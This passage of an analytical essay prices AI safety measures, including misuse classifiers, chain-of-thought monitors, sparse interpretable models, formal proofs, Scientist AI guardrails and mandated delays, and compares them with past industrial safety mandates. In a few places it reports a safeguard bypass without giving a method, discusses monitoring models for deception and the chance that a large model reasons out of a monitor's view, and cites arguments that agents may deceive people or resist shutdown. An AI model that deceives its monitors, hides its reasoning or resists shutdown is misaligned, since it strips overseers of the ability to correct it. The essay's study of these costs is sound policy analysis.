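The last overhead is consistent with the roughly 1 percent reported in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. Overhead fell from 24 percent in about a year, far faster than the cost of car safety equipment fell. Newer models and better engineering account for a factor of three, and the cascade and the probe account for most of the rest.

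The 1 percent figure is for Claude Opus 4, a large model. The same classifier would add a larger percentage to the cost of a smaller model, but even 5 percent more computing would account for only 1 to 2 percent of the price. Classifiers that cover more subjects would also cost more.

The improvement in refusals is less impressive than Anthropic makes it sound. Anthropic reports an 87 percent drop, from 0.38 to 0.05 percent, but the 0.38 came from the small 2025 sample. Cunningham and colleagues found that the older type of system refused only 0.073 percent of requests in real traffic. Measured against that figure, the drop is about 32 percent.

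The gain in security is also uncertain. Testers made about 198,000 attempts on the final, cheaper system and found one serious flaw. At the old system's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, but they would still have found one or none about 12 percent of the time by chance. The results are good evidence that the final system is no weaker than the old one, but only moderate evidence that it is stronger.

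These overheads exclude the cost of developing the safeguards. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the final system, and Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards in the month before it launched Claude Fable 5, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Even if this work cost $300 million a year, that would be less than 1 percent of Anthropic's 2026 revenue.

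### What users lose

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers to flag requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model's abilities. The weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered flagged requests instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, recorded it in about 8 percent of tasks across its main set of tests, mostly on science questions, and in 2 percent of tasks meant to resemble office work.

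Prices give a rough way to convert these rates into costs. Fable 5 costs twice as much per token as Opus 4.8. If the prices reflect what the answers are worth, a request rerouted from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 gets an answer worth half as much.

| Use of Fable 5 at launch | Requests, tasks or sessions rerouted | Price share |
|---|---|---|
| Office-style tasks | 2% | 1% |
| All sessions | Under 5% | Under 2.5% |
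| Artificial Analysis's main tests | 8% | 4% |
| Agents' Last Exam (long tasks) | 35% | 18% |
| Biology questions | Nearly 100% | Nearly 50% |

The conversion overstates the loss for customers who pay by the token, because an answer from Opus 4.8 also costs them less, and understates it for anyone whose task only Fable 5 could do.

A safeguard can barely change a model's average score while sharply lowering its score on some tasks. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports two sets of scores from the testing company Vals AI, one with Opus 4.8 answering the blocked questions and one that counts each block as a failure. The overall score was 75.1 percent with Opus 4.8 answering and 74.9 percent without, but the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93 to 56 percent. Software developers have to set up a fallback themselves,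 and those who don't would get results closer to the lower score. They get no answer to a blocked question, so the safeguard is a Max Tax for that task.

Anthropic knew the biology classifier was too broad. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months. With a six-month doubling time and *c* = 0.5, a one-month delay is equivalent to a price share of 6 percent, and a three-month delay to 17 percent. The average user therefore probably lost less from an early launch with a crude safeguard than they would have from waiting, but biologists bore most of the loss. In August a better classifier cut biology-related rerouting by about 85 percent, but Fable 5 still wasn't suitable for professional biology research.

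The cost has sometimes gone up. In June the US government learned that researchers had bypassed one of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and it imposed export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw the model from everyone for nearly three weeks. Anthropic argues that the flaw exposed no capability that weaker models lacked, but it added a stricter classifier, which flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests. By September, Artificial Analysis found that weaker models produced about 4 percent of the output in its tests of the updated Fable 5.1, or a price share of about 2 percent by the same conversion.

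At launch, customers paid nothing for a request that a classifier blocked before the answer began (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*). Anthropic now charges for such requests in some categories, including biology, to make coordinated attacks more expensive, according to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. A biologist with a harmless question can therefore pay for both the blocked request and the weaker model's answer.

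Some drawbacks of safeguards are hard to price. Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days to help it detect attacks, and the ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its private reasoning tests on those terms. Anthropic also secretly limited the model's help with developing advanced AI. It estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic (quoted in Willison, 2026), so they would account for at most 0.03 percent of the price. Researchers were still outraged, and as with the seat-belt interlock, the reaction was far out of proportion to the cost. Anthropic apologised and made the limits visible, but warned Fortune (2026) that users might see more false alarms as a result.

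### Monitoring the model's own behaviour

Constitutional classifiers stop people from misusing a model but don't make the model's own aims safe, so the alignment tax could exceed the low cost of screening. For example, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has some of the safeguards removed for selected users. Anthropic expects the two to be about equally aligned, since the classifiers only control which requests the model answers.

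OpenAI has studied a form of oversight closer to this problem, in which a second model, the monitor, checks a reasoning model's chain of thought for signs of deception or cheating. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict such properties of a model's behaviour. In almost every test, reading the chain of thought worked much better than looking only at actions and answers. Models with longer chains of thought were usually easier to monitor.

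A developer can use a small model that reasons at length in place of a large model that reasons briefly. The small model can match the large one and is easier to monitor, but it needs more computing per answer. OpenAI calls this extra computing the monitorability tax. One likely reason the small model is easier to monitor is that a large model can do more of its thinking in its activations, where the monitor can't read it.

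OpenAI measured the tradeoff by training a family of models over a hundredfold range of pretraining compute and comparing them at equal capability. It also considered spending the extra compute on longer reasoning by the large model instead. The large model would then be slightly more capable than the smaller one but much harder to monitor, so easier monitoring can also mean a small loss of capability.

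The announcement charts these trades but gives no overall figure, so any price share depends on an assumed multiplier. If only the computing for answers grows (*c* = 0.25), using 1.5 times as much gives a price share of 11 percent, and using twice as much gives 20 percent. The monitorability tax would count as substantial once the multiplier passed 1.44. A smaller model is cheaper to train, which would offset part of the cost, but the monitor needs its own computing, and users may have to wait longer for answers, which OpenAI left out of its comparison. OpenAI trained each model only once and measured capability only in maths, science and coding, so the size of the trade could be quite different for other work.

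There may be cheaper ways to get the same oversight. OpenAI found that asking a model follow-up questions about what it had just done, and reading the reasoning it produced in reply, made monitoring more accurate. A developer could limit this to suspicious answers, much as a cascade runs its expensive classifier only on suspicious exchanges. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes training that encourages a model to keep information about its output in its chain of thought. The training largely restored monitorability in models that had lost it and improved it in models that hadn't. If this works in the largest models, developers could pay for much of the oversight once, during training, instead of with every answer.

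## What safer designs and proposed delays are projected to cost

Classifiers and monitors are cheap partly because they leave the underlying model unchanged. Some researchers want to change the model itself so that people can read its workings or prove that it is safe. Others want developers to slow down or spend much more on safety research. Most of these ideas exist only as prototypes or proposals, so their costs are projections. The costs range from well under 1 percent of the price, for the paperwork that current US state laws require of a large developer, to a projected share above 98 percent for the most readable kind of model.

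### Models that people can read

A model's weights are numbers that set how strongly its parts affect one another. In an ordinary "dense" model, each neuron connects to thousands of others, and most neurons take part in many unrelated tasks. One explanation is that a dense model fits the computations of a much larger and tidier network into too few neurons.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, which OpenAI released in November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues tried to train the tidier network directly. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In their sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Neurons with so few connections can't easily spread an idea across the network, so it should be easier to work out what each one does.

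They tested this on 20 small Python coding tasks, such as closing a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could do it with every other part frozen at its average value. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. The quotation mark circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections. It detects the opening mark, records whether it is single or double, and copies that information to the end of the text.

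Some circuits were clear enough for the researchers to predict a model's mistakes. One model counts nested brackets by averaging over all the text so far, so they expected that a stray bracket in an earlier comment would distort the count and that a very long list would dilute it. Both caused errors, and the long lists did so in the whole model as well as in the isolated circuit.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. If computing makes up half the price of a dense model (*c* = 0.5), a sparse model would cost roughly 50 to 500 times as much, and the added cost would be 98 to 99.8 percent of its price. If effective compute doubles every six months, the extra computing is equivalent to a delay of 40 to 60 months.

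Part of the penalty comes from the chips. AI chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and in a sparse model most of those multiplications involve zeros. A chip can skip the zeros, but only with slower circuits. Nvidia's H100 does about 60 trillion operations a second on these, compared with 989 trillion on the fast ones. Gao and colleagues found that skipping is worthwhile once fewer than about 1 percent of the weights are nonzero. It would help less with training, which still has to calculate a change for every weight, including the zeros. The researchers expect dense models to stay more efficient even on chips designed for sparse ones, and they think sparse models are "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities."

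Engineering could still lower the cost a lot. Anthropic cut the extra computing for its classifiers about thirtyfold in a year. The same improvement here would leave a multiplier of roughly 4 to 34 and a price share of 62 to 94 percent, so the added cost would still be very large.

The multiplier comes from tiny models trained only on Python, so it may be quite different for models the size of a commercial system. Larger sparse models were more capable and easier to read, but the researchers had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

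A more realistic aim is to build and study a readable model about as capable as GPT-3, a 2020 model. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations. Training a sparse equivalent would take 3 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶, roughly the range of the largest training runs between 2023 and 2025. A leading developer could afford to do this once as an experiment, without paying a hundred times as much for every answer it sells.

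### Whether the circuits are real

A researcher who later repeated the experiment, using models trained on simple stories, also found small, readable circuits. But the search could also find circuits that the model doesn't use. The researcher invented a nonsense task in which the next word should be "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found about 30 parts that did this with over 95 percent accuracy, although the model had no reason to learn it. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 parts.

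In another test, the whole model handled a certain kind of sentence correctly 81 percent of the time, but many of the circuits extracted from it got almost all of them wrong. Anyone relying on those circuits would have wrongly predicted how the model would behave.

This criticism applies more to the search method than to sparse training. The replication also froze unused parts at zero instead of at their average, which made the circuits smaller and perhaps less faithful. The bracket tricks are decent evidence that at least some of the original circuits are real, though Gao and colleagues concede that their circuits don't pass the strictest tests of faithfulness.

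Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided the search by examining one weight at a time. They set each weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule describing those places, and the researchers tested the rule on new text. The table shows the percentage of nonzero weights for which a rule held reliably.

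| Model | Weights explained |
|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues | 15.0% |
| Drori's partly sparse model | 9.6% |
| Dense version of Drori's model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary small model | 0.4% |

Drori's 2026 model combines a sparse core with a dense output stage. It gives up less capability than a fully sparse model, but a smaller share of its weights passed the test. That comparison is rough because the two sparse models were trained on different text. Even in the best case, about 85 percent of the surviving weights had no reliable explanation, so a developer could accept the greater capability loss of a fully sparse model and still not understand most of what it does.

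OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) suggests reducing the expense either by finding more efficient training methods or by keeping the dense model and extracting sparse circuits from it. In early experiments, the researchers trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between the two. When they changed the sparse model's record of which quotation mark had opened the text, the dense model's output changed as they expected, but a second experiment worked less well.

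A developer could limit such a sparse companion to a narrow subject, such as deception. Customers would still use the dense model, so most of the cost would be a one-time research expense. But most of the dense model would remain unexplained, and the developer would have to know in advance which subjects mattered.

### Proofs about software and proofs about AI

A proof could rule out dangers that a readable model might only reveal. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The British research agency ARIA committed £59 million to a programme along these lines. That money is for research,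 and the cost of a finished system is unknown.

Ordinary software offers the best evidence on what proofs cost. Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that the code of seL4, the core of an operating system, does exactly what its specification requires. They reported in 2009 that the proofs took about 20 person-years, while designing and writing seL4 took 2.2, so the proofs made up 90 percent of the development effort. They expected the proofs for a similar project to take only 6 person-years, or about 75 percent of the effort.

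Such figures made proofs impractical for most software until very recently. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which Claude wrote in a collaboration with the company Theorem. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) says the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by feeding software unusual inputs. The 180 million lines average nearly 1.5 million per library, compared with about 200,000 for seL4.

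At the seL4 team's pace, 180 million lines of proof would have taken 18,000 person-years. The real saving in labor must be smaller, because machine-written proofs are often long-winded and these establish less. One result is that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, whereas the seL4 proof covers everything the kernel is supposed to do. Even so, work that used to take experts years can now be done for a hundred libraries at once.

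AI can do this work because a small, trustworthy program can check a finished proof. If Claude makes a mistake, the checker rejects the proof, so nobody has to trust Claude. Finding a proof is the expensive part, and AI has made it cheaper.

This may not lower proofs' share of the total cost, because AI has also made code much cheaper to write. If the costs of proving and programming both fall a hundredfold, proofs still make up 75 to 90 percent of the total. Their share falls only if the cost of proving drops by a larger factor than the cost of programming.

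A proof about a model's behaviour is a different problem, because nobody has a mathematical definition of "never help to cause a disaster" as exact as the one for "never write outside this block of memory." Cheaper proofs don't help much without such a definition. The effects of an AI system also depend on people, markets and other machines, and a proof that relies on poor assumptions about these could be valid but useless. Existing methods for verifying neural networks mostly prove much simpler things about much smaller networks, for example that a slight change to an image can't change its label.

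They make some other safeguards cheaper. A developer could run an untrusted AI on verified software that it can't break out of, or accept its code only with a proof attached. An adequate world model may also be possible in a narrow field with well-understood physics, such as balancing a power grid. The tax could then be moderate for that job, even if it remained at 100 percent for a general assistant.

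### An AI without goals

Most leading companies are building AI agents, which plan and act to achieve goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and colleagues argue that current training can lead agents to deceive people or resist being shut down. They propose an alternative called Scientist AI, which would explain the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories from data, and another would use them to answer questions, with an honest estimate of its uncertainty.

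Limiting an AI system to answering questions might reduce its capability only slightly for tasks such as judging which of several drug molecules is most likely to work. But much of the demand for AI is now for agents that write and test software for hours. A system that only answers questions can't do that work unless a person carries out each step, so the design comes close to a Max Tax for those tasks.

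Bengio and colleagues suggest that Scientist AI could also serve as a guardrail for ordinary agents. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm and block the action if that probability were too high. The agent would keep most of its usefulness, and the cost would depend on how much checking each action needs.

Bengio has said that the guardrail must be at least as intelligent as the agent it monitors. Suppose it therefore uses as much computing as the agent on every action. If the computing for answers makes up a quarter of the price, the guardrail would account for 20 percent of the new price. If it had to compare ten theories, each requiring that much computing, its share would be 71 percent. A first check that uses little computing and passes on only suspicious actions could cut these figures sharply, as it did for Anthropic's classifiers. But harmful plans can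 consist of steps that look harmless, so such a check might miss more here than it does with requests for dangerous recipes.

LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to develop the design, started in 2025 with about $30 million. Anthropic spent more than twice that on computing on an average day in 2026. The small research budget means that the design has had far less engineering effort than the agents it would compete with, but it isn't evidence of whether the finished system would be cheap or expensive.

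### Waiting periods

Developers could also slow down and keep the designs they have. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and opposes a complete pause, proposes a US law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a slower pace at the frontier. The speed limit would require developers to wait before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

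Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version and may lengthen it. It also moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that no safety incident prompted the delay. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work and has held back general releases until its misuse classifiers improve.

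The table shows what each delay would cost if all progress stopped for that long, counting 30 days to a month. The second column uses METR's 3.6-month doubling time for the length of task a model can complete. The price shares assume *c* = 0.5.

| Delay | Reduction in time horizon | Price share, effective compute doubling in six months | Price share, effective compute doubling in three months |
|---|---|---|---|
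| 14 days | 9% | 3% | 5% |
| Six weeks | 24% | 8% | 16% |
| 60 days | 32% | 12% | 23% |
| 90 days | 44% | 17% | 33% |

Losing 60 days would leave a developer with a model whose time horizon is about 18 hours instead of 27, and losing 90 days would leave it with one of about 15 hours. By this measure, Amodei's proposal would cause a substantial reduction in capability, proportionally comparable to what scrubbers or double hulls added to the cost of a power plant or a ship.

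These are upper limits, though, because researchers could keep working with the previous model and would lose only the extra help from the new one. If the new model makes research 25 percent faster, 90 days without it produce as much progress as 72 days with it, a loss of 18 days. With a six-month doubling time, the price share is then under 4 percent. If the new model doubles the speed of research, the loss is 45 days and the price share is 9 percent. The loss is therefore small while AI contributes little to AI research, and grows as self-improvement speeds up, which is when Amodei wants the wait to matter.

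The effect of a delay also depends on how often new models appear. Under a 90-day wait, a company that finishes a frontier model every three months would always be doing its research with the previous one.

Delaying the start of pretraining is closer to a full stop, but researchers can still use the extra weeks to improve the training method, and the company can use its chips for something else. Anthropic would probably lose more by falling behind competitors. Constantin reports that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart." A law that made every American developer wait would mostly keep them in the same order. That may explain why he recommends 60 to 90 days for everyone while Anthropic has so far imposed only 14 on itself. BNN Bloomberg attributes the gap to pressure from investors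 and competitors.

Either wait is short by the standards of other industries. Drug companies wait about 16 months for a decision on an application, more than five times the longest wait Amodei proposes. It is also unclear how much 60 or 90 days would improve safety. The delay would give evaluators time to test a model before it shapes the next one, but more time would not make a test reliable if it can't detect misalignment.

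### A third of the research budget

In October 2023, Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other leading researchers published *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*. They called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. This minimum would apply regardless of what the spending achieved.

The floor, as a share of the price, is a third of the share that pays for research and development. If research and development makes up 40 to 60 percent of the price, which seems plausible for a frontier developer, the floor is 13 to 20 percent. It would fall below the 10 percent threshold only if research and development made up less than 30 percent of the price.

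A company could meet the floor without raising prices by moving money from capability research to safety. If it had spent nothing on safety before, it would lose a third of its computing for capability research and fall 0.58 doublings behind, or about three and a half months at a six-month doubling time. The delay would be longer if having fewer capability researchers also slowed the discovery of better algorithms. Every major developer already spends something on safety, so the floor would take less computing from capability research and cause a shorter delay.

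The definition of safety research would matter a great deal, because a company could meet much of the requirement by relabelling work it would have done anyway, such as training on human feedback. A regulator could check a company's accounts far more easily than the quality of its research.

OpenAI's experience suggests that such commitments are easily broken when nobody enforces them. In July 2023 it promised to devote, over four years, 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling superintelligent AI. Less than a year later it disbanded the team responsible, and Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received close to that amount.

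### What current AI laws cost

The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest requirements on "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants. When the European Commission proposed the law in 2021, it estimated that a typical high-risk system costing €170,000 to develop would need €6,000 to €7,000 of compliance work and €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Together these would make up 5 to 8 percent of the total cost. Customers might spend another €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

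A study commissioned for the proposal gave a higher figure of about €29,000 per system, which is 17 percent of the development cost or 15 percent of the full cost. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposed the proposal, used this research to predict that the law would cost Europe €31 billion over five years. Researchers behind the study objected that 17 percent was a maximum, for companies that did none of the required work already, and that it applied only to the small minority of systems that count as high-risk. Their objection seems right, since a careful company would test and document such a system anyway, and the law does not add that part of the cost.

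Small firms may face the more serious problem. The same study put the cost of setting up a quality management system, the internal procedures that the law requires, at €193,000 to €330,000. For a firm with no such procedures and a single €170,000 product, the system would account for 53 to 66 percent of the combined cost of the two, while a large company could spread the cost of its system over hundreds of products.

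American state laws on frontier AI require less. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, and New York's RAISE Act is similar. In 2025, Will Rinehart, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute, asked several language models to estimate the hours needed to comply with an early version of the New York bill. The estimates ranged from roughly 1,000 to 3,000 hours in the first year. At $300 an hour, 3,000 hours cost $900,000, which is under 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that makes $500 million a year, and about 0.003 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The method is weak and the final law differs from the early version, but the estimate would have to be too low by a factor of 50 or more to matter.

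These estimates cover paperwork but not the safeguards that a company promises in its framework and then has to maintain, which could cost far more. But the laws mostly let developers choose their own safeguards, so a company can leave out any that it expects to be expensive.

The fines are also too small to force a developer to accept a substantial safety cost. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, and the AI Act's fines for providers of general-purpose models reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. American carmakers that broke the exhaust limits of the 1970s risked a fine on each car of about twice its price. A developer facing a safety cost of 20 percent of its price would save money by paying a 3 percent fine instead, unless regulators also kept its model off the market, as the European Commission can.

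## Economic models and arguments on whether the comparison holds

The table puts past mandates and AI safety measures on one scale, ordered by the midpoint of each range. "Measured" figures come from pricing the equipment that firms sold or from monitoring systems that customers used. Researchers worked out the "reconstructed" figures afterwards from cost records, productivity or test scores. "Projected" figures are estimates for something nobody had yet done at scale. Most of the AI figures assume that computing makes up a quarter to a half of the price.

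| Price share | Past mandate | AI safety measure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.2% | | Paperwork under US state AI laws | Projected |
| 0.2–0.4% | | Screening for dangerous requests, 2026 | Measured |
| Under 1% | Double hulls, in the price of oil | | Reconstructed |
| About 1% | Seat-belt interlock | | Reconstructed |
| Under 2.5% | | Rerouted requests, all Fable 5 users | Measured |
| 1.4% | Frontal air bags, 2019 | | Measured |
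| 1.5–7% | California's 1990 electric car quota | | Projected |
| 5% | Frontal air bags, first 10,000 cars | | Reconstructed |
| 6–11% | | Screening for dangerous requests, 2025 | Measured |
| 7–10% | Pollution controls, 1981 car | | Reconstructed |
| 9% | All car safety equipment, 2019 | | Measured |
| About 10% | Drug approval; scrubbers | | Reconstructed |
| Up to 12–17% | | Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Projected |
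| About 15% | Coal mine safety, in mining costs | | Reconstructed |
| 13–20% | | A third of research budgets for safety | Projected |
| 17–19% | Carbon capture, 2015 rule | | Projected |
| 2–46% | | Ability lost in safety training | Reconstructed |
| 23–47% | Nuclear safety | | Reconstructed |
| 43% | Carbon capture, 2024 rule | | Projected |
| 20–71% | | Guardrail as capable as the agent it checks | Projected |
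| Nearly 50% | | Rerouted requests, biologists | Measured |
| 65% | Safer table saws, cheapest model | | Projected |
| 98–99.8% | | Models that people can read | Projected |

No past safety mandate has cost nearly as much, in percentage terms, as the most extreme alignment tax (the added cost of making an AI system safer). The largest cost a whole industry has paid is for nuclear safety, which makes up about 35 percent of the price of the electricity, an added cost of 54 percent. A safer AI system that needed a hundred times the computing would have an added cost of about 5,000 percent, some 90 times as much.

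Even if no past safety mandate has been ruinous, a future one could be. Governments rarely adopt rules that look ruinous, so there are few historical examples of very high costs. AI also differs from cars and reactors in ways that could make a huge cost bearable or a fairly small one intolerable.

### A cost that every seller bears

A rule that raises every seller's costs equally, as the double-hull rule did for tanker owners, puts no seller at a competitive disadvantage. The size of the cost may therefore matter less than how evenly it is spread across sellers.

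*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI labs that each choose how much of their computing to use for making their models more capable. Faster research lets a lab sooner build an AI that surpasses human experts, but it raises the chance of a catastrophe that would destroy every lab's profits. The labs also compete for a commercial prize. If one lab reaches that level of AI *t* months before another, its odds of winning relative to that rival are e^(0.075*t*).

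If only one of three evenly matched labs accepts a 12-month delay, its chance of winning falls from 33 to 17 percent, but if all three accept it, each still has a 33 percent chance.

Racing greatly increases how much safety a lab wants to gain before it will slow down. Gan adds up the monthly risks of catastrophe to get a cumulative hazard, then calculates how much an extra month must reduce it to be worth the wait. The reduction needed is 0.25 percentage points for labs choosing a common speed and 8.3 points, or 33 times as much, for a lab that is racing. About 7.5 of those 8.3 points come from the contest between labs, and another 0.5 from each lab counting only a third of the danger it creates.

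In Gan's main scenario, three racing labs finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If they chose a common speed to maximise their joint profits, they would take 69 months, and the chance would fall to 6 percent. For one developer acting alone, falling 51 months behind would be like needing about 360 times the computing, or a price share of 99 percent. If only one lab slowed to the common speed, the risk would fall to 57 percent, achieving about a quarter of the possible reduction.

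These numbers describe a scenario, and nobody has estimated them from data. The 75 percent comes from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the 0.075 to make the model produce the assumed racing speed. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead, a racing lab's requirement is 7 times the common one. Labs would probably still accept much more delay together than alone.

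A rule that applies equally to every lab is also less effective if it leaves the labs free to choose their speed. In Gan's model, if every lab had to spend 25 percent of its computing on safety instead of 5 percent, the labs would race faster, and the risk would fall only to 54 percent. They would put the remaining 75 percent into capability research and leave nothing for customers. No real company would do this, but the labs in the model do because Gan leaves out the revenue from serving customers.

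The main weakness of the evenness argument is that treating sellers equally doesn't stop buyers from switching to something else, as American utilities did when they chose coal plants over reactors. If every AI developer's price rose fiftyfold and customers' total spending stayed the same, they would buy a fiftieth as much AI. They would do the rest of the work with people, ordinary software or AI from sellers the law doesn't cover.

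A national law can't reach every seller. In *Racing to Safety*, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel argue that American policymakers largely rule out ordinary regulation because they think it would hold back only American firms. They propose tax credits for safety research, incentives for customers who buy secure AI products, and recovering tax benefits from unsafe developers. Taxpayers would bear some of the cost, as they would have for carbon capture. This could work if safety made up a moderate share of the price. If it made up 98 percent, the government would have to pay $49 of every $50 to keep safer AI as cheap as its rivals.

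Firms might also slow down without any rule. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high enough, both keep to the pace of safety research, because each would lose its future profits in a disaster. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is stable.

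For example, suppose racing would make both firms' profits grow by 10 percent a year, but safety research can keep up with only half that speed. Slowing to that pace would cost them 5 points of growth, so both do better by slowing down if racing carries a risk equivalent to more than about 5 percent a year. Executives who doubt the danger are unlikely to think the risk is that high. Secrecy raises the threshold, because a firm that can hide its progress can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

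### Falling prices as a cushion

AI is getting cheaper so quickly that customers might barely notice a large safety cost. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, compare this to the price of a car dropping from $50,000 to $296 in two years.

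In one case, the price of AI fell even faster. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model cost about 30 cents a question to score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, notes that a newer OpenAI model got roughly the same score in mid-2026 for 0.04 cents a question.

If a safety rule multiplies the price by *m* and the price of a given ability falls *f*-fold a year, the old price returns after

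12 × ln(*m*) / ln(*f*) months.

Falling prices also helped offset the cost of safety equipment in cars, but they fell slowly. Between 1970 and 2002, the price of a new car of constant quality fell by about 1.8 percent a year relative to other consumer prices. The table compares that rate with three estimates for AI, assuming that computing makes up half the price.

| Compute multiplier *k* | New price, as a multiple of the old | AI, 13-fold yearly fall | AI, 5-fold yearly fall | AI, 2.1-fold yearly fall | Cars |
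|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.1 | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 7 weeks | 5 years |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 months | 3 months | 7 months | 23 years |
| 3 | 2 | 3 months | 5 months | 11 months | 39 years |
| 100 | 50 | 18 months | 29 months | 5 years | 220 years |

At Roodman's rate, a rule that doubled the price of using AI would set users back about three months, and a hundredfold increase in computing would set them back a year and a half. The same hundredfold increase would delay a developer by 40 months if effective compute doubled every six months. The difference is probably because making a known ability cheaper is easier than reaching a new one.

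Other estimates show slower price declines, which would offset less of the cost of safety. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, counted all the tokens that models used on each test and found that the price of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold each year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, adjusted the posted prices of thousands of models for quality and found that they fell by only about half each year. Zhu's estimate changes considerably when suspect tests are left out, so the true rate is very uncertain.

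Zhu also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models use more tokens for each job, so by that measure there is no cushion. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best models on these tests was rising 3- to 18-fold a year. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) reports that prices halve in about 13 months for cheap models and 19 months for mid-range ones, but that flagship models show almost no steady decline. Falling prices therefore do little to cushion customers who always buy the best models, though they do protect those who are happy with last year's ability.

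Benchmarks may also exaggerate the fall. Developers often make a small model by training it to imitate a large one. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, such models do unusually well on benchmarks but tend to be more brittle in other uses.

A safer design might not share all the savings either. Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold yearly fall in price to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition. Many of those algorithms, like the chips, suit ordinary dense models. If a readable model couldn't use them, its price would fall more slowly than its rivals', and its extra cost relative to theirs would grow every year.

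Even with the full cushion, going back 18 months would be a large loss, equal to about five doublings of METR's time horizon. A customer who can now give AI a 27-hour task would be limited to tasks of about an hour. That customer was presumably satisfied 18 months ago, but may now compete with firms whose AI can do much more.

### When a penalty is larger than a lead

In a close race, a loss of capability may harm an AI developer more than an equal financial cost. The developer can borrow to cover higher costs, or a government can subsidise them, but neither loans nor subsidies can recover the months in which a rival overtook it.

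The leading closed models, which customers can use only through their developers, have a short lead over open-weight models, which anyone can download. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) compared them on an index that combines many tests. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

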